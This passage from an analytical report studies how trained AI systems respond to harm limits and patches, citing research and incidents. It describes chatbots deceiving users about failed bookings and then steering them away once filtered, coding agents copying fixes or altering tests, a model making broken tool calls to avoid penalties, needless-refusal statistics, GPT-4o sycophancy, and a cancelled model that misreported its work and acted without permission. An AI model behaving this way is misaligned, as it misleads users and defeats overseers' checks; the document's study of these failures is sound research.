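The result for the rival cost model goes against the claim. The result for the Safe RLHF cost model goes in the predicted direction, but the counts are too small to distinguish it from chance. Both policies were finished models, and they differed in more than the cost model. A better test would keep one cost model fixed and have people judge the policy's replies at several points during training.

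The apparent size of an improvement can depend heavily on how it is measured. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the rival cost model rated 98 of the Safe RLHF policy's replies unsafe, compared with 14 from the policy trained against that cost model. Human judges compared the two policies on 1,172 prompts and found the policy trained against the rival model less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. This advantage is clear but much smaller, although the human comparison included ordinary prompts as well as jailbreaks.

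### Rewarding helpfulness times safety

OpenAI trained earlier models such as o3 to decide from a prompt whether to answer or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this can be with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

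Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. It then trains by reinforcement learning on a simple reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. A reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline replies fall in between.

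Suppose a reply with some risky detail scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, while a more cautious reply scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives 0.72 for the first reply and 0.6 for the second, so training favours the borderline reply. The cautious reply would win if its helpfulness score were above 0.72. It could reach that score by offering indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative, which the helpfulness score also rewards.

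This reward has no fixed limit, so any loss of safety lowers it. It falls more when the reply is more helpful. Lowering safety from 1 to 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.18 for a reply with helpfulness of 0.9, but by only 0.04 for one with helpfulness of 0.2.

The product also gives a severe violation and a useless refusal the same reward, zero. If the safety grader mistakenly gave full marks to one violation in ten, a harmful reply with a helpfulness score of 0.9 would earn 0.09 on average, which is more than the useless refusal. A refusal that offered a good alternative and scored 0.5 for helpfulness would earn far more than either. Rewarding indirect help therefore makes training safer as well as more useful, because the model can earn more by offering such help than by giving harmful replies that the grader sometimes misses.

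Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training in a controlled experiment on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Both answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the replies. Safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. Among safe replies, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. Much of that last gain could come from refusals that offered advice or alternatives.

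The comparison of released models showed larger gains. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may account for only part of the improvement.

When the new models gave unsafe replies, the harm was usually less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. This is expected of a model that gives as much help as the policy permits and sometimes goes a little too far. A model that only chooses between answering and refusing can make a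 much larger mistake, because it may answer a dangerous question in full.

Human reviewers rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without relying on OpenAI's graders or seeing its content policy. In the controlled experiment, they considered 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They considered 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's. These results suggest that the gains were not just errors in the automatic grading. Still, the reviewers considered about one reply in ten unsafe, even after training that multiplied the reward by a safety score.

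### Needless refusals

Refusing a harmless request gives up helpfulness without preventing any harm. A model that often does this therefore falls short of the best permitted policy, however much slack it has.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports human judgments on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes 250 harmless questions with alarming words and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. The Safe RLHF policy responded appropriately to 221 of the harmless questions and needlessly refused the other 29, or about 12%. The policy trained with the rival cost model needlessly refused 25. But the Safe RLHF policy also failed to refuse 21 of the 200 harmful prompts. Needless refusals therefore don't prove that a policy is well inside its harm limit, because a policy can refuse harmless questions and still reach the limit by answering harmful ones.

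OpenAI's test on biological risks gives better evidence that the refusal-trained model could have been more helpful at the same level of measured safety. Yuan and colleagues included some prompts that only sounded dangerous, to measure needless refusals. In the controlled experiment, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale.

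Too large a weight on harm can have a similar effect. In the 2026 experiments on choosing among finished replies, the multiplier that met the limit for one model was 0.6. Raising it to 2 made the selected replies less helpful and only slightly safer.

Training a model against a harm measure that reacts to alarming words can teach the model to avoid a topic altogether. A companion chatbot trained this way might change the subject whenever a user mentioned suicide. Its measured harm would fall well below the limit, but a user who needed to talk could be worse off.

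## Blocking one harmful strategy and getting the next most similar one

A company that finds a harmful habit in its chatbot can forbid that habit instead of limiting harm in general. Suppose the companion chatbot uses style C, which makes users feel guilty for leaving, and the company adds a penalty of 100 for every reply that induces guilt. Suppose training has also produced style E, in which the characters break off a story at its most exciting point late at night. Style E harms users as much as C does, and its engagement score is 9.8, compared with 10 for C and 8 for style B, which is merely warm. With the penalty in place, E scores highest, so the chatbot switches from C to E. Engagement falls by 0.2 and true harm stays the same.

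Raising the penalty to 1,000 would change nothing, because style E never triggers it. The company could add a second penalty for unfinished stories and a third for the strategy that replaced them. The small loss of engagement is a warning sign, because style C scored 2 points more than style B. If banning style C lowers engagement by only 0.2 points, some other strategy must be providing the remaining 1.8.

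### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. In his example, programmers build an AI to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and then to researching a new drug that no penalty covers. When the programmers penalize any plan in which an AI or a machine forces drugs on people, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise heroin. Each patch seems to work until the AI's options grow again. Eventually the AI is too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

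The argument has three preconditions.

1. The system searches for whatever serves its goal. If it chose an act for its consequences, a similar act with the same consequences is a natural replacement.
2. The domain is too rich for designers to list the replacements. In tic-tac-toe, they can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. Nobody can check every chemical or social trick that could do the job of heroin.
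3. The system has no complete specification of what people value. Chess is also too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program can have an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches.

The third precondition is the least obvious, because "make people happy, but not in some awful way" sounds simple to anyone who already knows what counts as awful. A system needs that knowledge to follow the instruction, and Yudkowsky argues that labelled examples are unlikely to convey all of it, so the problem returns whenever the system gains new options. A patch's success on a weak system is therefore limited evidence that it will work on a stronger one.

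Substitution differs from settling at a numerical limit. Under a limit of 2 marked conversations per 1,000, the chatbot uses more of style C until the count reaches 2. A ban on guilt can reduce the count of forbidden replies to zero while the harm continues in another form, and measured harm may be far from any limit. Evidence of substitution therefore supports the measurement claim, not the boundary claim. Substitution also needs a different response, because lowering a binding limit from 2 to 1 halves measured harm, but a stricter rule about guilt does nothing about unfinished stories.

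### Whether anyone would build such a system

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, found the concern basically sensible, but he took it as an argument against any design that pursues an explicitly defined goal and patches the bad solutions. Such designs looked doomed to him for many reasons, and he expected reasonable people to work on ones that were at least not obviously unworkable. He saw a rule of the form "do X but not Y" as just one example of an ad hoc stand-in for what people care about.

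Yudkowsky replied that he expected advanced systems to search a rich set of options for the best one, and that Christiano might disagree. He guessed that Christiano was thinking of systems that choose actions a person would approve of, and predicted that these would turn out to search the same way once someone worked out the details. Christiano was not sure that any real disagreement remained.

Both positions have some support from later practice. Much current training uses learned judgments of whole replies, as Christiano's view would suggest. But companies also train products, such as the coding assistant Composer (discussed below), on rewards that they patch when something goes wrong.

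A language model's concept of harm is also much broader than a list of banned drugs. A judge model asked whether a reply is harmful can recognize cocaine, a new drug and an advertisement for heroin as versions of the same problem. This weakens the second precondition, because designers don't have to name each replacement. But the judge must still be right about the unusual replies that training produces. If the judge only selects training data, the trained model must also learn the judge's concept rather than a narrower one.

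### The booking experiment

The closest test rewarded a chatbot for pleasing its users while a judge with a general concept of harm removed bad conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the chatbot using the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

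In the booking task, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see, and users tend to give poor ratings if the chatbot admits the error. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to respond less directly, either by casting doubt on the user's plan or by carrying on as if it had never tried to book.

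GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. With this filter in place, the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead of falsely claiming that bookings had gone through. In the paper's example, it asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather. The user still doesn't find out that the tool failed, and this deception is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which most travellers would eventually discover.

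Williams and colleagues had expected the filter to work here as long as the judge could see the tool's responses. They showed it those responses, explained that the user couldn't see them and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. They also tried four versions of the filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of principles;
- a five-point harm scale, with removal of anything above 2;
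- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations used as bad examples instead of discarded.

The move toward steering appeared in all four. Penalizing the conversations the judge caught did not solve the problem, because the judge missed many of the subtler ones.

The chatbot had sometimes used steering even without the filter. The filter removed the most rewarding dishonest response and left a less rewarding one that still pleased users more than the truth did. This matches the argument's prediction. The system didn't need to be capable of long chains of planning, because repeatedly favouring the best-rated conversations was enough to produce this behaviour.

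### Where filtering helped and where it failed differently

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour in the experiment's other three tasks. In one, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use. In another, they wanted agreement with their political views. In the third, they were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot's advice affected what they did. No version of filtering was clearly the best, and combining the best features of two versions did not improve the results further.

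For the harmful habits and the political questions, the judge filtered fairly well, and the conversations it passed were much less problematic than the chatbot's average output. Yet the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline cases among them. This failure differs from the one in the booking task because a judge can be roughly right about every training example while the chatbot generalizes from mild flattery to serious encouragement. Giving the judge a broader concept of harm would not necessarily prevent that.

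The trained model's own concept of harm did not prevent harmful advice either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained on the harmful-habits task whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, and it answered no. The same model told a simulated user with a methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to get through the week. It had learned to respond this way to users whose profiles suggested they depended on its advice.

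Mixing ordinary safety data into training had little effect on this behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

A patch can also look complete because few users encounter the harmful behaviour it missed. When only 2% of simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A limit on average harm permits this kind of concentrated harm. The model could even use an arbitrary cue to identify vulnerable users. In one version, their profiles mentioned red objects and the other users' profiles mentioned blue ones, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described how gullible the users were.

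The experiment has several limits. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The tool's error message also told the chatbot not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have helped it discover the strategy of steering users away from booking. The models were small. Training on user feedback also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful, but that check didn't test what happens after filtering. Three of the four filters only removed conversations from the training data, so they didn't teach the model that those conversations were bad.

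### Exploits that followed a patch

The booking experiment compared separate training runs, each with a filter that stayed the same. Wahi distinguishes this from co-adaptation, in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy adapts to the repair in further training. Some of the clearest examples come from games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from the researchers involved.

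In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area originally had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalized leaving it. With further training, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall so the seekers couldn't use them. Both later tricks relied on flaws in the physics simulator.

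Agents trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of winning the battle. After the researchers fixed this, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well for them, so the researchers had to change the area's boundary as well.

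These cases show that fixing one exploit often leaves others, but the later exploits were not especially similar to the first. For example, riding on a box has little in common with running away behind a wall. The strategies were more similar in the booking task, where the chatbot first hid an error with a lie and then hid it with a distraction.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) automated the cycle of exploit and patch. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan meant to score as highly as possible. Another model works out what the plan would achieve. Each successful exploit leads to a new written rule, and later plans that break any of these rules earn nothing.

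After ten rounds of six plans each, the trained model had found strategies matching 61% of the historical amendments. A model that saw the growing list of patches without any training matched 43%, and one that wrote all 60 plans at once without seeing any patches matched 54%. Training on the results, not the patches alone, therefore drove the search for new loopholes.

Larger penalties made little difference. Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The first exploit took longer to appear, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. This is probably because, as with the penalty on guilt, a successful exploit avoids the penalized outcome.

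They then extended training to 100 rounds in five of the simulated systems.

| Rules simulated | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the model kept finding loopholes. Many patches targeted the visible way of scoring points and not the mechanism behind it, so later plans could follow a patch's wording and still use the same exploit. But the table also suggests that patching had some success. The later loopholes were numerous but tended to score lower. Three of the five best scores came in the first 12 rounds, and by the end almost no plans passed.

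In the drug-patent system, the model found strategies in an order that resembled the real history. It first proposed delaying cheaper generic drugs with repeated automatic 30-month stays, which Congress stopped in 2003. It then proposed paying competitors to stay out of the market, a practice the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Its later plans moved patients to slightly altered versions of a drug, a tactic that proposed laws would restrict. The model may have read about all of these strategies during its original training, so the sequence is weak evidence that it could anticipate a new loophole.

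This study also bears on whether a broad concept of harm is enough. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to judge its own strategies, it identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It was good at recognizing openly illegal or unethical strategies but bad at recognizing problems that came from an ambiguous procedure or from several rules interacting. However, loopholes are not always harmful, and the airline strategies included some that many people would consider sensible, such as travelling with only hand luggage and comparing fuel surcharges. Another limitation is that a different language model did the scoring and matching, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled matches.

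### Closing a whole route

Software tasks let researchers block a strategy more completely. Researchers often train and test coding agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the project's stored history may contain the fix, which an agent can copy instead of solving the problem.

*AuraForge* (2026) describes an attempt to hide only the parts of the history that contained the solution. In preliminary tests, agents kept exploiting the rest, because a feature usually develops over many separate changes by different programmers. The researchers then deleted the entire history and blocked internet access. Deleting everything meant they no longer had to decide which records revealed the answer, a problem of the kind in Yudkowsky's second precondition.

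Closing one route is not enough if another leads to the same answer. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model with access to both the project history and the internet passed 39 of 60 trials, or 65%. It used a shortcut in 19 of those 39. In 17 it copied the fix from the history, and in 7 it downloaded code from outside, including 5 in which it did both. Deleting only the history would not have stopped the 2 that relied on downloads alone. With both routes closed, the pass rate was 50% and no trial showed any cheating. A smaller model used the shortcuts much less often, which supports Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable systems find more ways around a rule.

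The timing of a block may also matter. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked such shortcuts throughout training and warned the model whenever it tried to look up a solution. When the researchers lifted the block after training, performance fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to use the shortcut well, so its attempts succeeded less often than ordinary problem-solving. Blocking a strategy before the model learns it may therefore leave the model with less skill to transfer to a substitute.

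*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried to contain an exploit without blocking it. Its two models had to write an arithmetic expression that satisfied a test, but they could also alter the test. During training, the researchers added an instruction about the loophole to the prompt, and the models cheated almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, both models almost stopped cheating, so the habit depended on the prompt. The task has few files and a simple definition of a correct answer, so it is more like tic-tac-toe than a conversation with a lonely user. The second and third preconditions are not met.

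When developers can't close every route, they can examine how a model reached its result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that models could keep seeking shortcuts after the known leaks were reduced. Its remedy is a monitor that reviews the commands, files and network connections behind each solution and corrects the reward if the success looks suspicious. This covers shortcuts that nobody listed in advance, but the monitor still has to recognize the substitute, which was also the problem in the booking task.

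### When the honest option earns more

Blocking a harmful strategy works if the best remaining strategy is the one the designers intended. This may explain much of the difference between the coding results and the booking task. A coding agent that can't copy a solution can still earn its reward by fixing the bug. In the booking task, the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it, so honesty was never rewarded and training would tend to favour any substitute for the blocked strategy that the judge missed.

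In some of the games, too, one change was enough when it removed the exploit's advantage. A program playing *Pokémon Red* earned reward for seeing new images and got stuck watching animated flowers and water. Its developer raised the amount of change that counted as new, and the program began to explore the map. A robot hand trained on human approval learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Both fixes improved what the reward measured instead of adding a penalty for flowers or hovering.

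Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows the difference between discarding bad behaviour and penalizing it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they train the model on the responses of real users. At first, they discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a negative reward.

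Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt is worth −0.4 on average, while a broken call is worth 0. If a broken call also earns −1, the honest attempt is the better choice. Cursor reports that it fixed the problem with this kind of change, by counting broken calls as bad examples.

A subtler version of the problem appeared when the model edited code. Part of the reward depended on the code it wrote, so the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies that contained edits fell until the company noticed and changed the reward again. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the first repair led to the second problem. Simply penalizing questions would have been a poor solution, because some requests are unclear.

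They also argue that real users make such exploits harder to sustain, since people trying to get work done will notice and complain. That is plausible for broken code but less so for a companion chatbot, whose users may enjoy the conversations that harm them and return the next day. If the reward is return visits, the company's ban on guilt would work only if every harmful style it had not banned scored below 8.

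## Observations of platforms, assistants and firms near a limit

Social networks faced the same problem before the chatbot company did. They earn money when people keep looking, but they forbid some of the posts people look at most. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, published a note on how the company decides what to remove and what to leave up. The full text is in *info FB nav misinfo working group call* (2020), an email from a Facebook employee that the Dutch health ministry (VWS) later released.

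### Facebook's borderline posts

Zuckerberg wrote that, according to Facebook's research, people engage more with a post on average as it gets close to the limit of what the rules allow. This happened wherever the company set the limit, even with posts that people later said they didn't like. His examples were photos that stop just short of nudity and offensive posts that fall just outside the definition of hate speech. He thought the pattern might also apply to the groups people join and the pages they follow.

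The finding supports one condition of the boundary claim, that reward keeps rising with harm right up to the limit. But it concerns engagement per post, so it doesn't show that posts cluster near the limit, or that the people who write posts or the software that ranks them move toward it.

Facebook published very little data. Its note gives no figures for the pattern, only two curves, which Packt Hub described in a news report. One shows the natural pattern of engagement and the other shows the pattern after Facebook's correction. Neither has a numerical scale, so a reader can't tell whether posts near the line got 5% more engagement or five times as much.

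Outside researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence, because Facebook did not release its scores for how close each post was to the line. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed people more angry political posts and more hostility toward the other side, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose. This agrees with Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with things they dislike. But the study covered a different platform and did not measure how close posts were to breaking any rule, so it can't confirm that engagement rises as posts approach the line, wherever the line is drawn.

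### Moving the line or sloping it

Many people responded to the problem by proposing a stricter line. Zuckerberg accepted that this is sometimes worth considering but argued that it leaves the incentive in place. For example, suppose posts range from 0 to 10 in how sensational they are, Facebook removes everything above 8, and a post gets 100 views plus 10 for each point. A writer who wants the most views will write posts at exactly 8, which get 180 views each. If Facebook moves the line to 6, the writer will write posts at exactly 6, which get 160.

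The stricter line still lowers the most sensational permitted post from 8 to 6, and lowering a binding harm limit works the same way. Zuckerberg's objection is stronger if people are drawn to whatever is nearly forbidden, because a post at 6 would then become more attractive once 6 was the limit. His note doesn't separate this explanation from a general attraction to sensational posts, and the published curves fit both.

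His remedy was to show a post to fewer people the closer it gets to the line. Suppose Facebook doesn't restrict posts up to 4, then cuts distribution by 20 percentage points for each further point. A post at 4 still gets 140 views, but a post at 8 reaches only a fifth of its natural audience, or 36 views. The writer now gets the most views at 4, far inside the line. Like the graded safety score in OpenAI's safe-completion training, the penalty grows as a post approaches the line.

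The slope has to be steep enough that reach falls faster than engagement rises. If Facebook cuts distribution by only 5 points for each step above 4, the writer does best at 7, with about 145 views. Facebook can set the slope correctly only if it knows the shape of the engagement curve.

Facebook also has to detect how close a post is to the line, which is harder than detecting a clear violation. In 2018, its systems were uneven even at the easier task. Of the content Facebook removed, they found 96% of the nudity before anyone reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech. Human reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten for some types of content. If the software underestimated how close a writer's posts were to the line, the writer would keep a full audience, so selection can favor such errors under the slope as it can under a fixed limit.

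Zuckerberg implied that the change had already reduced the extra engagement for photos near the nudity line, but again gave no numbers. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) studied a related policy in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites that repeatedly share misinformation*. Engagement per post fell significantly after a group or website had shared two or more links that fact-checkers rated false, so demotion can reduce engagement. However, that policy punishes repeat offenders for past posts, and the study doesn't show whether demoting posts more as they get closer to the line makes writers more moderate.

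Facebook's current rules reduce the visibility of borderline posts less uniformly than Zuckerberg planned in 2018, when he intended to reduce it by default and let people opt to see more of them. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, still lists problematic or low-quality content that Facebook shows less to everyone. But for borderline content, such as sexually suggestive photos, gory images or near-hate speech, it describes personalized ranking that makes the posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them.

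This may respect people's wishes better, but it weakens the incentive for writers. In the steep-slope example, if the reduction applies to only a quarter of the audience, the writer's best choice moves back from 4 to 7. Much also depends on how Facebook learns what people prefer. If it relied on clicks, people who engage with such posts and later say they dislike them would count as willing viewers.

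### How a sycophantic ChatGPT passed its tests

Outsiders have a more detailed record of deployed chatbots, mainly because OpenAI explained one failure at length. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

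The update had gone through four kinds of checks, which OpenAI described a few days later. The second row's result and the third row's figures on return visits come from reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
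| Tests on small groups of users | Ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Evaluations of some other misbehaviour, including deception, mostly tracked progress and could not block a release by themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the omission was not due to a lack of known methods.

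The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

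OpenAI acknowledges that it then had to choose between these impressions and the numbers, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. Part of that response was a higher return rate, which could not show that users were better off. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though their heavy use may have been a result of their problems rather than the cause.

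OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Restoring the earlier version, from late March, didn't fully solve the problem. That version was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. The company had no score for sycophancy, so it had no measured level to return to.

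### A missing measure, not a crowded limit

The update doesn't support the boundary claim, because OpenAI had set no limit on sycophancy. It also isn't a clear case of training that exploits errors in a harm measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls it reward hacking, because the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. That describes an error in the score that OpenAI maximized. The safety evaluations contributed by failing to detect the result.

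OpenAI's sycophantic model most closely matches the earlier mathematical example in which measured and unmeasured harm both raise engagement, but the limit covers only measured harm. A stricter pass mark on the existing safety evaluations would not have helped OpenAI, because the model did well on them. Only the expert testers' impressions provided a check based on a different source of information. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

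The gap in measurement extended beyond this update. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't establish how much harm any particular version caused.

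### Scores after OpenAI began to measure

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for two of these harms. One covers replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis, delusions or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update that month raised the share of acceptable replies from 51% to 98% on the emotional reliance test and from 27% to 93% on the mental health test.

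A more conversational model, GPT-5.1 Instant, followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares it with the two earlier versions of ChatGPT's default model.

| Version | Acceptable replies, emotional reliance | Acceptable replies, mental health |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 68.8% | 25.1% |
| October 2025 | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| November 2025 (GPT-5.1 Instant) | 94.5% | 88.3% |

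From October to November, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance and from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health. These were the two largest increases among 13 categories, and both are in areas where a warmer manner would be likely to cause problems. The new model did better in seven of the other categories, including hate and harassment.

Commercial pressure was also high at the time. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If a company makes a product much safer and then gives up some of that safety to make it more appealing, it is using up slack, as the boundary claim would predict.

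The evidence for that reading is thin. OpenAI doesn't connect the lower scores to the usage goal. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and their results are unstable. The August model scored 51% on emotional reliance in one document and 69% in the other, a far bigger difference than the decline in November. In early tests with real users, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly worse than the October version on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. Most importantly, OpenAI published no pass mark for either score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 94.5% is close to the limit or far inside it.

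A case from September 2026 comes closer to a limit on a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model gave up less easily on tasks but had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking users for permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it from giving up when the task gets difficult.

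This time OpenAI had measured the harm before release and had a standard, which the model failed. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The limit was binding because it ruled out a version that was better at its work. The cancellation doesn't show how close the next released model was to the limit. That model would be at the limit if OpenAI reduced the two faults just enough to pass, but it might be well inside if OpenAI found a different way to make the model persistent.

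The second outcome is possible, since OpenAI reported that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. A developer does not have to choose between these goals, at least while it can still improve both.

### Firms and cars just inside a threshold

A single case can't show whether policies collect at a limit, because its score might be close to the limit by chance. Economists use a method called bunching for data on many cases. They check whether more cases fall just on the favourable side of a threshold than they would expect from the rest of the distribution.

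French labour law provides one of the best-known examples. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and drawing up a formal plan before large layoffs. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found fewer than half as many firms with 50 employees as with 49. Larger firms are generally rarer than smaller ones, but that would explain only a slight drop.

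The firms just below 50 were also more productive than firms of their size normally are, as one would expect if the law kept some of them from growing. From the distortion in firm sizes, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of national income when wages are slow to fall, and at 1.3% when wages adjust freely.

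American cars show the same behaviour at many thresholds. The US gas guzzler tax depends on a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon. A car rated at 22.5 or more is not taxed, while one rated at 22.4 is taxed $1,000. The tax rises again below 21.5, 20.5 and so on down to 12.5, below which it is $7,700. An extra tenth of a mile per gallon can therefore save $1,000 or more at some cut-offs, but improvements between cut-offs save nothing.

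In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) examined these ratings. If carmakers ignored the tax, each final digit should account for about a tenth of cars. They found too many cars just above the cut-offs at .5 and too few just below. Carmakers had evidently made small design changes to qualify for the lower tax. A tax that changed smoothly with every tenth would have removed the reason to stop at .5, much as Zuckerberg's slope is meant to remove the reason to stop at the line.

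Coincidence would not explain the pattern in either example. Both show an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the legal cut-off and a shortage just on the other side, as if cases had moved across. A preference for round numbers would produce too many firms with 50 employees, not 49. Among cars, the pattern repeats at cut-offs a full mile per gallon apart, and no ordinary feature of engineering would favour ratings that end in .5.

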